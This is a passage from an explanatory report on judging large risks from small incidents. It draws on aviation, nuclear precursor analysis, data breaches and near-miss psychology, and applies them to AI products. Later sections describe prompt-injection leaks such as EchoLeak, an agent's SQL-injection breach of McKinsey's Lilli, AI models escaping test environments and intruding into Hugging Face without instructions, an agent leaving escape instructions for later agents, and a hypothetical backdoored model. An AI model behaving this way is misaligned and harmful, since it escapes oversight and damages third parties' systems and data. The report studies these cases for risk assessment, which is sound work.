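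### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

Aviation provides the most difficult evidence for anyone who uses small failures to judge larger risks. In *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared the safety records of major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. They calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die on each airline, then checked whether this risk was higher on airlines with more non-fatal events per flight.

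Airlines with more minor incidents were, if anything, less deadly. The correlation between the rate of minor incidents and the risk of death was −0.10, and for serious non-fatal accidents it was −0.34. Barnett (1997) had already noted in *Up Where We Belong* that removing minor events from the tally made it a worse measure of the risk of death. The trend over time was similar. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on American domestic routes, while a passenger's risk of death fell by a factor of three.

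These correlations are much less certain than they look, because there were few major airlines and very few fatal crashes. With ten airlines, for example, an observed correlation of −0.34 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.4. An airline's past death risk also predicted its future risk poorly. USAir's death risk from 1987 to 1996 was about five times that of its main competitors, but in the previous decade it had been roughly five times lower. Barnett and Wang attribute such reversals mostly to chance. If an airline's fatal crashes don't predict its later ones, it is not surprising that its minor incidents don't either.

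The study shows that ranking airlines by incident rate would have been useless to a passenger. One possible reason is that an airline whose pilots report every fault will have a worse record than one whose pilots don't. The study doesn't show that minor incidents are harmless, or that airlines with many of them are safer.

Barnett and Wang nevertheless wanted safety professionals to learn whatever they could from each incident to prevent similar ones. An engineer who finds a cracked part can inspect every aircraft of that type, even if the number of cracked parts doesn't predict which airline will crash next. MIT News reported in 2024 that airline passengers were about 39 times safer per boarding than in 1968–1977, although that figure alone can't show how much of the improvement came from studying incidents.

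### Calculating how close a reactor came to disaster

Some close calls are common enough to compare directly with accidents. In a runway incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. American airports had 199 incursions of the most serious type from 1994 to 2007, and three incursions in that period killed people. Nuclear plants have had too few meltdowns for such a comparison, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the danger by calculation.

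The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, examines events at working reactors. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to break down. They start with a model of the plant that lists the safety systems and how often each one fails. They then mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave the other systems at their usual failure rates, and recalculate the probability of core damage.

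Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power, and the core will overheat only if the emergency generators and a steam-driven pump both fail. If the generators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the pump has an independent 1 in 20 chance, the probability of core damage is 1 in 20,000. If inspectors then discover that the pump was already broken, its chance of failure becomes 1 and the probability of core damage rises 20-fold to 1 in 1,000, even though nobody was hurt in either case.

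The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes an event as a precursor if the estimated probability of core damage given that event is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. When a fault went undetected for some time, analysts calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage over that period.

One significant precursor was found in 2002 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. Boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through a crack in the lid of the reactor vessel and eaten a hole through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold the pressure, kept the water in. The NRC's analysts considered how likely the lid was to give way, and how likely the emergency cooling was to fail if it did. They concluded that the plant's faults had raised the probability of core damage by about 0.006,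 or 1 in 170, which is 6,000 times the threshold for a precursor. A count of injuries or accidents would not have included this event.

An earlier failure at Davis-Besse had also given the industry a clear warning. In September 1977, a relief valve there stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they closed off the leak in about 20 minutes. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and operators made the same mistake. This time the reactor was near full power, the leak lasted more than two hours, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that engineers at the company that designed both reactors had understood the earlier event, but that nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

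The calculation relies on a model, which can't include a sequence of failures that nobody has thought of and may understate the risk if two systems that look independent can fail together. The result is also hard to check, since no American commercial reactor has suffered core damage since 1979. Still, unlike an incident count, the calculation makes analysts state which protections failed and which were still working.

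### Forecasting data breaches

Data breaches are closer to AI security failures than rock falls or reactor faults are, because people cause many breaches on purpose. *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether visible signs of neglect could forecast breaches. The researchers collected 258 measurements that an outsider can make of an organisation's network. Some recorded poor management, such as misconfigured servers. Others recorded malicious activity coming from the network, such as spam, which suggests that attackers already control some of its machines. The researchers trained a program on these measurements and more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014.

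The program flagged 90% of the organisations that suffered an incident and 10% of those that did not. A flag was therefore nine times as likely for a future victim as for anyone else, which is strong evidence by the standards of this field. But most flags would still be wrong if breaches were rare. If 10 organisations in 1,000 had a breach, the program would flag 9 of them and 99 of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged organisations would be victims.

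A badly configured server may predict a breach even if attackers never use it, because the same neglect leaves other weaknesses. A small fault can therefore be informative about an organisation even when it has no direct technical link to the larger failure. BP's Texas City refinery is a reason for caution about this kind of inference, because the company's care about seat belts did not extend to pressure valves.

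Forecasting how large a breach will be is much harder. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed a decade of American breaches from 2005 and found that they had become neither larger nor more frequent. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches and the Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) studied large breaches up to 2015 and found that the most extreme were getting worse. The exponent of its power law fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means that very large breaches became more common relative to large ones. Both results can be right, because the worst breaches can grow while the typical breach stays the same. In that case, someone who watched only ordinary breaches would have missed the change.

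Wheatley and colleagues also estimated that no breach at the time could exceed about 200 million records, and expected this maximum to grow by half over five years. Within months, Yahoo disclosed a theft from 500 million accounts, and then a second theft, which it eventually said affected all three billion of its accounts. The thefts had happened in 2013 and 2014, so attackers had already exceeded the estimated maximum many times over when it was calculated, but the public didn't know.

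A more recent case shows how an ordinary weakness can cause an extreme loss. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. The remote-access page they used did not require a second proof of identity. The breach affected about 190 million people, the most of any known breach of American health data. Many minor break-ins exploit the same omission, and the Instagram takeovers of 2026 also depended on accounts without this protection. The loss at Change Healthcare was so large because the login gave access to so much data.

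### Whether AI products meet the same conditions

In these industries, small failures were informative when they followed the same causal path as a disaster. Rock falls, the releases from the Texas City stack and the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did, but strained backs and slips did not. To judge how close an event came to disaster, people also had to know which barriers remained and how reliable they were, which the NRC's analysts usually know.

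Prompt injection largely meets the first condition. An assistant that follows a planted instruction and sends out one harmless file takes the same steps as one that sends out a company's most sensitive records. The severity depends on what the assistant could access, much as it depends on high energy in Manuele's exception. A chatbot that insults a customer is closer to a slip on a refinery floor. If a vendor reports that embarrassing answers have fallen by half, a buyer learns little about whether the product would leak data.

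It is less clear that small failures follow the same path as the feared disaster when that disaster is an AI system pursuing its own aims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are more relevant to that danger than a hijacked mail assistant. But researchers still dispute whether such behaviour could grow into a lasting attempt to escape human control, whereas engineers already knew how a stuck valve could lead to a meltdown.

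Outsiders seldom know enough about the remaining barriers. A hypothetical mail assistant has three protections: the model follows only 1 in 100 planted instructions, a filter misses 1 in 20 dangerous links, and a limit on outside servers fails 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, 1 malicious email in 20,000 succeeds. If a researcher then shows how to get past the filter every time, 1 in 1,000 succeeds. With real figures, a vendor could rate each reported flaw the way the NRC rates a reactor fault. EchoLeak would rate very badly despite having no known victims, because the researchers got past every protection between the email and the data.

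Deliberate attackers make such a calculation much less reliable than it is for a reactor. A pump that fails 1 time in 20 does so whatever anyone intends, but an attacker can try many emails on their own copy of an assistant, keep one that gets past all three protections, and send it to thousands of companies. That email's chance of success could then be close to 1, even though each protection performed well against a random sample of attacks. Publicity can also increase the danger, which it doesn't do for rock falls, because criminals can learn from a report how to use a flaw before every customer has installed the repair.

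The speed at which AI systems change further weakens the comparison. Yorio and Moore could use one year's accidents to predict the next year's deaths because a mine usually has much the same rock, equipment and managers from one year to the next. An AI assistant can change within months. Its next model may resist attacks better, while new connections to customers' data make each successful attack more harmful. Predictions based on last year's incidents would then overestimate how often attacks succeed and underestimate the harm each one does.

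Losses from AI products may also be less independent than those in mining. A roof collapse in Kentucky doesn't affect a mine in Nevada, but thousands of companies can use the same AI assistant, and one flaw in it exposes them all at once. Each company's record of minor failures could look reassuring until an attacker found that flaw.

Despite these differences, engineers can learn from a single AI security failure, as they do from single events in aviation. To make that possible, a report on the failure needs to include which protections failed, which ones held, and what the system could have reached if those had failed too. Vendors often announce only that they have fixed the flaw and know of no affected customers. A similar notice about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2002 would have mentioned that the plant had replaced a corroded reactor lid and that nobody was hurt, but not which protections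 had failed or held.

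## How people and institutions react to incidents

When a vendor announces that it has fixed a flaw and knows of no affected customers, some readers will worry less than they did before they heard of the flaw. Psychologists have repeatedly seen people relax after a near miss. They have also seen people make the opposite mistake and distrust other machines after one makes an error, even though the others may not share the cause. How strongly people react to an incident therefore doesn't show how strong the evidence from it is.

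### Why a near miss can reassure people

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, call an event a near miss only if chance averted the disaster. Their examples on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, are a random pattern of trees that saves a house from a mudslide and a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they argue that managers count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards.

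In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on how often failures occurred, but only some also read a paragraph about a near miss. Those who read it tended to choose the riskier option. This was a mistake because they already knew the risk from the data. If one in three storms of a certain kind hits a town, a lucky escape doesn't change the chance that the next one will hit.

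People who don't know the risk in advance can learn something about it when they escape harm. But a near miss usually also shows that at least one protection failed, and people who remember only that nobody was hurt ignore that evidence.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied the effect with floods and hurricanes in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. In much of this research, people say what they would do in a described situation, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real emergency.

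In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. They call the first kind of near miss "resilient", since it makes the system look strong, and the second "vulnerable", since it makes the system look weak. Dillon-Merrill (2020) concludes that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, because people with different near-miss experiences judge the same facts differently.

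Someone could accurately describe EchoLeak either way. In the resilient version, researchers found a flaw in Copilot, Microsoft fixed it, and no customer lost data. In the vulnerable version, one email from a stranger got past every protection on a company's files, and the first people to discover this happened to be honest. The experiments suggest that the choice of wording could change how many customers take precautions, even though the evidence is identical.

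### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation that survives many near misses may come to regard them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her work on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather could damage the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts how NASA officials knew of the problem but repeatedly approved launches. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

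Each shuttle flight that returned safely made the damage to its seals look more acceptable. But the shuttle had flown only 24 times before Challenger's last launch, too few to rule out a very high risk. If every launch had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, there would still have been about an 8% chance of 24 successes in a row (0.9²⁴). The seal damage was more informative than the safe landings because it showed that a safeguard was already failing.

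In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that developers should treat a language model's output as untrusted and put security checks between it and anything it can affect, but companies let agents act on that output directly. Because this usually goes well, they relax further and sometimes stop requiring human approval for the agents' actions. Teams abandon precautions without ever deciding to. They take a temporary shortcut under pressure to ship, the product keeps working, and after a while they forget why the precaution was there.

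Rehberger points to vendors that urge customers to use agents while warning them that the agents might compromise their computers. He also mentions agents that have formatted hard drives or wiped a production database with no attacker involved. His worst case is a model with a hidden backdoor that makes it run an attacker's commands on certain dates. Since many companies rely on the same few models, such an attack could work in many places at once.

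However, relaxing a precaution is not always a deviation. A company might drop a check because experience has shown that it serves no purpose. That experience has to include something that tests the check, such as a year of well-designed attacks. Rehberger's complaint is strongest against companies that drop a check after a year of honest email, which doesn't test it.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short commentary on the essay, Willison (2025) asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic harm. He has also forecast a disaster involving AI agents comparable to the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

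OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Vaughan's pattern better than it fits Willison's forecast. OpenAI's staff kept testing despite weeks of warning signs. But the intrusion happened in a test, not in a product that customers had gradually come to trust, and it did far less damage than the disaster the forecast is named after. The case therefore supports Rehberger's account of how organisations drift, but provides little evidence about whether prompt injection in ordinary products will cause a catastrophe.

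### Holding one system's failure against others

People can also generalize too far from a failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, mostly about errors in government services. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky.

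The average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. A random person from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 60% of the time. Longoni and colleagues found gaps of similar size in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

These first results might instead reflect an existing belief that algorithms are less reliable, because participants gave their ratings only after reading about a failure. A later study therefore gave all participants an average error rate of 35 to 40% for unemployment benefit calculations. The gap remained, at 5.44 against 4.77. Participants also thought algorithms were more alike than people are, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Their scores on a quiz about AI made no difference,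 so a little more technical knowledge is unlikely to solve the problem.

| What participants learned | Expected error by another algorithm | Expected error by another person |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier one had failed | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| An earlier one had failed, and different contractors train very different algorithms | 4.64 | 4.45 |

The table shows that the gap almost vanished when Longoni and colleagues told participants that the states' algorithms had little in common. The wording nearly gave participants the answer, since it described the algorithms as too different to group together. Still, the result suggests that people were reasoning about similarity and were not simply hostile to machines.

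Whether such people overgeneralise depends on how alike the systems are. Two states that buy benefits software from unrelated contractors may have little reason to expect the same errors. But language models share a vulnerability to planted instructions, so someone who became suspicious of every mail assistant after hearing about EchoLeak would have been right, even if they were acting on a vague sense that all AI is the same. The same reaction to the 2023 ChatGPT leak would have been wrong, because an ordinary bug caused that leak.

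An algorithm's failure in one place could discourage people elsewhere from claiming money they are entitled to. In one study, parents and pregnant women read about errors in a state's family benefits and then rated how reluctant they would be to apply in their own state if they needed the money. Their average reluctance was 3.97 out of 7 when an algorithm had made the errors and would also handle their claim, compared with 2.93 when people filled both roles.

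Human oversight also removed the extra suspicion. Participants who read about a failed algorithm rated the chance of error at 5.39 for another algorithm acting alone, but at 4.30 if a person would make the final decision. The lower rating is sensible if the person really checks the result, but Rehberger's account suggests that people tend to drift toward approving whatever appears on the screen as a system keeps working.

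*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) partly confirms the finding for moral judgements. In the first study, 720 participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately installed malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then thought worse of other assistants of the same kind, but the effect did not differ significantly between chatbots and people. In the second study, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 participants judged AIs or humans in general. This time, participants thought worse of AIs in general after the AI's misconduct, but not of humans in general after the human's.

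The first study found no difference, which is a reason not to treat the bias against AI as universal. The bias seems to grow when the category is broad. This is worrying for public debate because news stories often refer just to "AI", whatever caused the failure.

### Losing trust after seeing a mistake

Better-known research concerns trust in the system that made the error. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict business students' performance from their applications. One group first saw 15 predictions by a statistical model, with the true results. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

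In this first study, with 361 participants, choosing the model would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still less willing to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform.

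Participants had heard that thoughtful analysts built the model, then discovered that it missed a student's true ranking by about 23 percentage points on average. They understandably lost some confidence in it. Among people who saw only the model's results, average confidence fell from 3.04 to 2.49 out of 5. The mistake, however, was to switch to an alternative that missed by about 27 points. Confidence in the human forecaster fell significantly in only one of the four studies that measured the change, even though the human's errors were larger.

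Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different task, predicting how many airline passengers left each American state. People made nearly twice as much error as the model. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it, both in the first version, with 410 participants, and in a direct replication with 1,036. Among only those who had seen the model outperform the human predictions, however, the effect was significant only in the larger version (p = 0.111 in the smaller). Another study found the same reaction when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

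Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes an experiment in which people relied on a human adviser only about 5% less after bad advice, but largely abandoned a computer adviser that made the same mistake. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm can learn reduced this aversion. After a security failure, the same message could reassure customers too much, because a vendor that blocks one attack may not have made the model any harder to mislead.

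The aversion varies with circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (a standardised difference of −0.21). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating of a human option would be higher than a random rating of an AI option about 56% of the time. The preference varied with the task and with what the researchers called the AI. MIT Sloan reports on another meta-analysis, of more than 160 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment.

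Individuals also differ in how much they trust algorithms. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, participants could invest in funds run by people or by algorithms, and roughly equal numbers favored each. Those who expected algorithms to do well gave less weight to the algorithms' errors. A failure that confirms one person's distrust can therefore barely affect another's confidence, much as people with different starting beliefs disagree about warning shots.

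Familiarity also seems to affect how harshly people judge an algorithm's failure compared with a person's. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told participants that either an admissions officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When participants believed colleges normally used human officers, they rated the algorithm's failure 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the officer's 4.23. When they believed algorithms were the normal method, they rated the algorithm's failure 4.91 and the officer's 4.60, so the gap shrank by more than half.

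People will therefore probably judge AI assistants' mistakes less harshly as the assistants become ordinary office tools. That would correct an unfair bias against AI predictions about students, but if an assistant can send out private files, the same leniency could be the early stage of the drift that Rehberger describes. The experiments don't distinguish between these cases because they measure whether people treat identical errors alike, and AI security failures often have no human equivalent. For example, a person who receives an email telling them to send the company's files to a stranger will usually notice something odd.

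That difference can mislead people. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the summary of experiments in which people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy and AI successes on tasks that humans find hard. Observers may wrongly conclude that an assistant is bad at everything because it obeyed a stranger's email, or that a model has broad abilities because it broke into a company. The second mistake is more likely to alarm a government.

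### Why officials reacted to the July 2026 intrusion

On 3 August 2026, the leaders of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing on the Hugging Face intrusion. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general called the intrusion "unprecedented and alarming" and told OpenAI to preserve all relevant data. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) compares this response with reactions to several earlier incidents and finds little that was new in July.

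| Incident | What the AI did | How people learned of it | Response in Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state hacking campaign, disclosed in November 2025 | Did 80 to 90% of the work | A dedicated report by Anthropic, with front-page coverage | A hearing shared with quantum and cloud computing |
| Attacks on nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Did about 75% of the work | Reports by less well-known security companies | Little |
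| Escape by Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April 2026 | Left its test environment and posted on public web pages | A passage in a 244-page document from Anthropic | Little |
| JadePuffer extortion attacks, discovered in July 2026 | Apparently ran an attack from start to finish | A security company's report and specialist news sites | Little |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Broke into another company without instructions to do so | Announcements by both companies | Letters from Congress and fifteen states |

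The size of the harm does not explain the pattern. In the Mexican case, attackers stole hundreds of millions of records, including tax files and records of domestic violence victims. Investigators also found that Claude, without anyone suggesting it, had identified a water utility's control systems as a valuable target and worked out a possible way in. American officials had less reason to act because the victims were foreign, but the press also paid the case little attention. The OpenAI models took far less data but provoked a much stronger response.

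The vividness of the story partly explains the reaction to the July case, and Digital Spirits gives this explanation some weight. An AI that escapes from a laboratory and attacks a company sounds like science fiction, and officials can follow the story without technical knowledge. But three months earlier, Mythos Preview had also escaped from a test environment and acted on the open internet without instructions, though that incident had no victim. Having a named company as the victim may have made the July case easier to report and given officials a specific question to put to OpenAI.

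Digital Spirits puts more emphasis on who disclosed an incident and how. OpenAI announced the intrusion prominently and called it unprecedented, while Anthropic left the Mythos escape deep inside a long technical document. The two events were similar, so the difference in disclosure may have affected how people reacted. In November 2025, however, Anthropic's dedicated report on the Chinese campaign received plenty of coverage, and political interest still faded within weeks.

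Novelty probably mattered more than that comparison's title implies. In the Chinese campaign, human operators guided Claude, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face. Digital Spirits acknowledges in a note that the models' use of a previously unknown software flaw made the OpenAI case more serious than Anthropic's. JadePuffer also appeared highly autonomous, but criminals had deployed it deliberately, so it raised fewer questions about whether an AI company could control its own models.

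Timing may also explain the response. In June, President Trump had signed an order setting up a framework for vetting the most advanced models before release, as ABC News notes, so Washington was already paying attention to their hacking abilities. Anthropic then disclosed its own test incidents on 30 July, four days before the letters. Officials were therefore responding to what looked like a pattern across two companies, and the earlier incidents may have made them more likely to see one. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially when the case that drew the response differs from the others in several ways.

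The letters are weak evidence about how dangerous the intrusion was. The fifteen signatories had all read much the same disclosures and news reports, so their assessments weren't independent. The attorneys general did cite reporting on earlier warning signs inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left later agents instructions for escaping. But both companies revised their explanations weeks later, so some of the best evidence that the models' behaviour was at fault came out after the strongest public reaction.

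Specialists disagreed about the incident from the start. Some told the Associated Press (AP) that such mishaps were part of the trial and error of security work, and others thought the outcome was unsurprising because OpenAI had turned off safeguards. Zahra Timsah, whose company sells AI governance tools, wanted developers to test containment before release and compared this to fitting seat belts before a car is driven. Nate Soares, who had argued in 2022 that governments would respond badly even to a clear warning, told the AP, "I think we've got to take this as a warning shot". He wanted countries to work together to stop making the models smarter.

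Soares could consistently urge governments to act while doubting that they would. By December 2026, they had done part of what a warning might prompt. Bloomberg reported that month that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that official interest had lasted longer than it did after the Chinese campaign. The companies had also tightened their monitoring and testing. But developers were still making their models more capable, so the warning had failed by Soares's standard, though someone who mainly wanted safer test environments could reasonably consider it a partial success.

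## Deployment decisions where sensitive data is at stake

When another organisation's AI assistant leaks data, a hospital needs to know whether patient records could leave its own systems in the same way, whatever the leak shows about larger dangers. The answer depends mostly on facts the hospital can check, such as what its assistant may read and where it can send data. The same applies to a bank, a law firm or a public body.

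### Deciding whether an incident is relevant

An incident matters most to a deployer that uses the component that failed, which may not be the product named in the headline. *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes two examples. In the first, a researcher found three databases without passwords that held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the AI chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair business. In the second, the security company CodeWall directed an autonomous hacking agent at Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and in less than two hours the agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 confidential files. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had reached client data outside CodeWall's test.

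The McKinsey case is relevant even to a law firm that doesn't use Lilli. The agent got in through SQL injection, a fault much older than chatbots, and the breach exposed so much because McKinsey stored the conversations in plain text. Any firm that keeps a readable log of what its lawyers ask an AI tool has a similar store, whichever model it uses. The agent could also have rewritten 95 of Lilli's standing instructions, so an attacker could have changed the advice consultants received without stealing anything. A bank should therefore ask what an intruder could alter, as well as what they could read.

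If the component matches, the deployer should check which data the assistant can reach, what it can do without approval, and how data could get out. Suppose two hospitals use Copilot. One lets it read clinicians' email, including messages from strangers, and search a drive full of referral letters. The other uses it only to tidy up staff rotas that a manager pastes in. EchoLeak should have worried the first hospital, which had combined private data, outside content and a possible way for data to get out, but it gave the second little reason for concern. Access also determines how damaging a leak would be, since an assistant that can search a whole archive can expose far more than one that opens a single record at a time.

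The answers have to come from current settings, because permissions tend to grow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, gives a hypothetical example. A company gives an AI purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

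Deployers also need to know whether a repair removed the cause of the failure. A company that used ChatGPT in 2023 had little reason to distrust it a year later because of that year's leak, since OpenAI had removed the cause. Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as David C warned, so customers should assume that a patch blocks only one way of carrying out the attack unless the vendor shows otherwise. Customers who don't need the assistant to read outside messages can block its access to them.

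A few months without reported flaws are more reassuring to a deployer if the vendor discloses flaws promptly. Researchers and vendors usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, because publishing it earlier would help criminals, so a short delay doesn't reflect badly on the vendor. But if a vendor often takes as long as Microsoft took to disclose CoSnitch, a few months without reports provide almost no reassurance. A useful disclosure also gives customers enough detail to search their own logs.

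A deployer can test its own system against a reported attack. A hospital could put an invented patient's record in a test account, send that account an email modelled on the attack, and check whether the system leaks the record. If it does, the hospital has much better evidence that its system is vulnerable than any news report could provide. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the system is safe, because real attackers will try other wording.

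An organisation can also be exposed to AI it never deployed, as Hugging Face was when OpenAI's models broke into its servers. In *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a note from the law firm Allens, Bloch uses the incident to raise questions for company boards. Does the incident response plan cover an attack by an autonomous agent? Are test environments, which often contain real data, as well protected as live ones? Could staff still use AI in an emergency if commercial models refused to analyse the attack? Bloch relied on OpenAI's early explanation, which the company later revised, but the questions remain sound because none depends on why the models attacked.

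### Ranking past incidents by relevance

Few deployers have time to read thousands of incident reports. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a system that picks out the past incidents most relevant to a given product. Its collection covers 2,034 incidents from a public archive called AIAAIC and 10,443 products, mostly from the launch site Product Hunt. A language model, GPT-4o, describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the industry and the scale of use. The system then calculates

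relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The variable s is the similarity of the two written descriptions, the βs are weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. To set the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 product-incident pairs. Technology type received the largest weight (1.178), followed by industry (1.058).

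GPT-4o compared RiskLens's recommendations for 50 new products with those of a simpler method that looks only at similar wording. Without knowing which method had produced which recommendation, it preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For 150 products from the twenty months after the training data ended, it preferred RiskLens in 128 (85.3%). For one product, a digital wallet for storing receipts, RiskLens suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's conversations and account details, while the simpler method suggested a dispute about the images used to train an art generator.

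This evaluation is partly circular because GPT-4o supplied the ratings used to train the system and then judged the results, so a system trained to reproduce those ratings should do well. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This helps, but the check was small and done by people who built the system. A better test for deployers would be whether the incidents ranked highest for a product resembled the failures it later had.

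Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with some experience of AI, including graduate students and researchers, to assess a product's risks before and after using RiskLens. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, but there was no control group, so an extra hour of thinking might have had the same effect. In response to participants' comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, such as existing safeguards, the mechanism of the failure and the country's laws. GPT-4o then preferred the system in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). That figure isn't directly comparable with 86.2%, because they had also changed the judging criteria in response to the comments.

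For security decisions, the way RiskLens adds up matches is a serious weakness. In the expanded version, a match on industry counts four times as much as a match on existing safeguards and more than twice as much as a match on the mechanism of failure. A hospital would therefore tend to see incidents from other hospitals, even if they came through a component it doesn't have. Adding up matches also doesn't account for the fact that one missing condition may rule out the failure. An assistant that can't send data out can't leak it by that route, however many other features match. RiskLens is better for finding incidents to read about than for deciding which ones apply.

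### Three options and what they are worth

Suppose an organisation has decided that an incident is relevant to its own assistant. It can keep using the assistant fully, restrict it, or withdraw it. Full use is worth 1 million a year in saved time. Restricted use, in which the assistant no longer reads outside email, is worth 0.5 million and cuts the chance of a leak by four fifths. A leak would cost 20 million. Under full use, the yearly chance of a leak is 20% if the product has a structural flaw and 1% if it doesn't.

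Given a 10% subjective probability of a flaw, full use has a 2.9% chance of a leak per year (0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 1%). The expected loss is 0.58 million, which leaves full use worth 0.42 million. Restricted use has a 0.58% chance of a leak and is worth 0.38 million.

| Belief that the product has a structural flaw | Full use (millions a year) | Restricted use | Withdrawal | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
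| 10%, before any news | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 | Full use |
| 10.5%, after a failure that sound products have almost as often | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 | Full use |
| 25%, after a failure three times as likely in a flawed product | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0 | Restricted use |
| 62.5%, after a failure caused by planted instructions | −1.58 | −0.02 | 0 | Withdrawal, narrowly |

Because a leak would be so expensive, restricting the assistant can be the better choice even when the product is probably not flawed. In this example, restricted use becomes better once the organisation puts the probability of a flaw above about 11%. An organisation that starts at 10% is already close to that threshold, so small errors in its other estimates could affect the decision more than news of the incident. For instance, if full use were worth 0.9 million instead of 1 million, restricted use would have been better even before the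 incident.

The same incident can justify different decisions at organisations with more or less to lose.

| Cost of a leak | Best option at a 10% belief | Best option at a 25% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Full use | Full use |
| 20 million | Full use | Restricted use |
| 50 million | Restricted use | Withdrawal |
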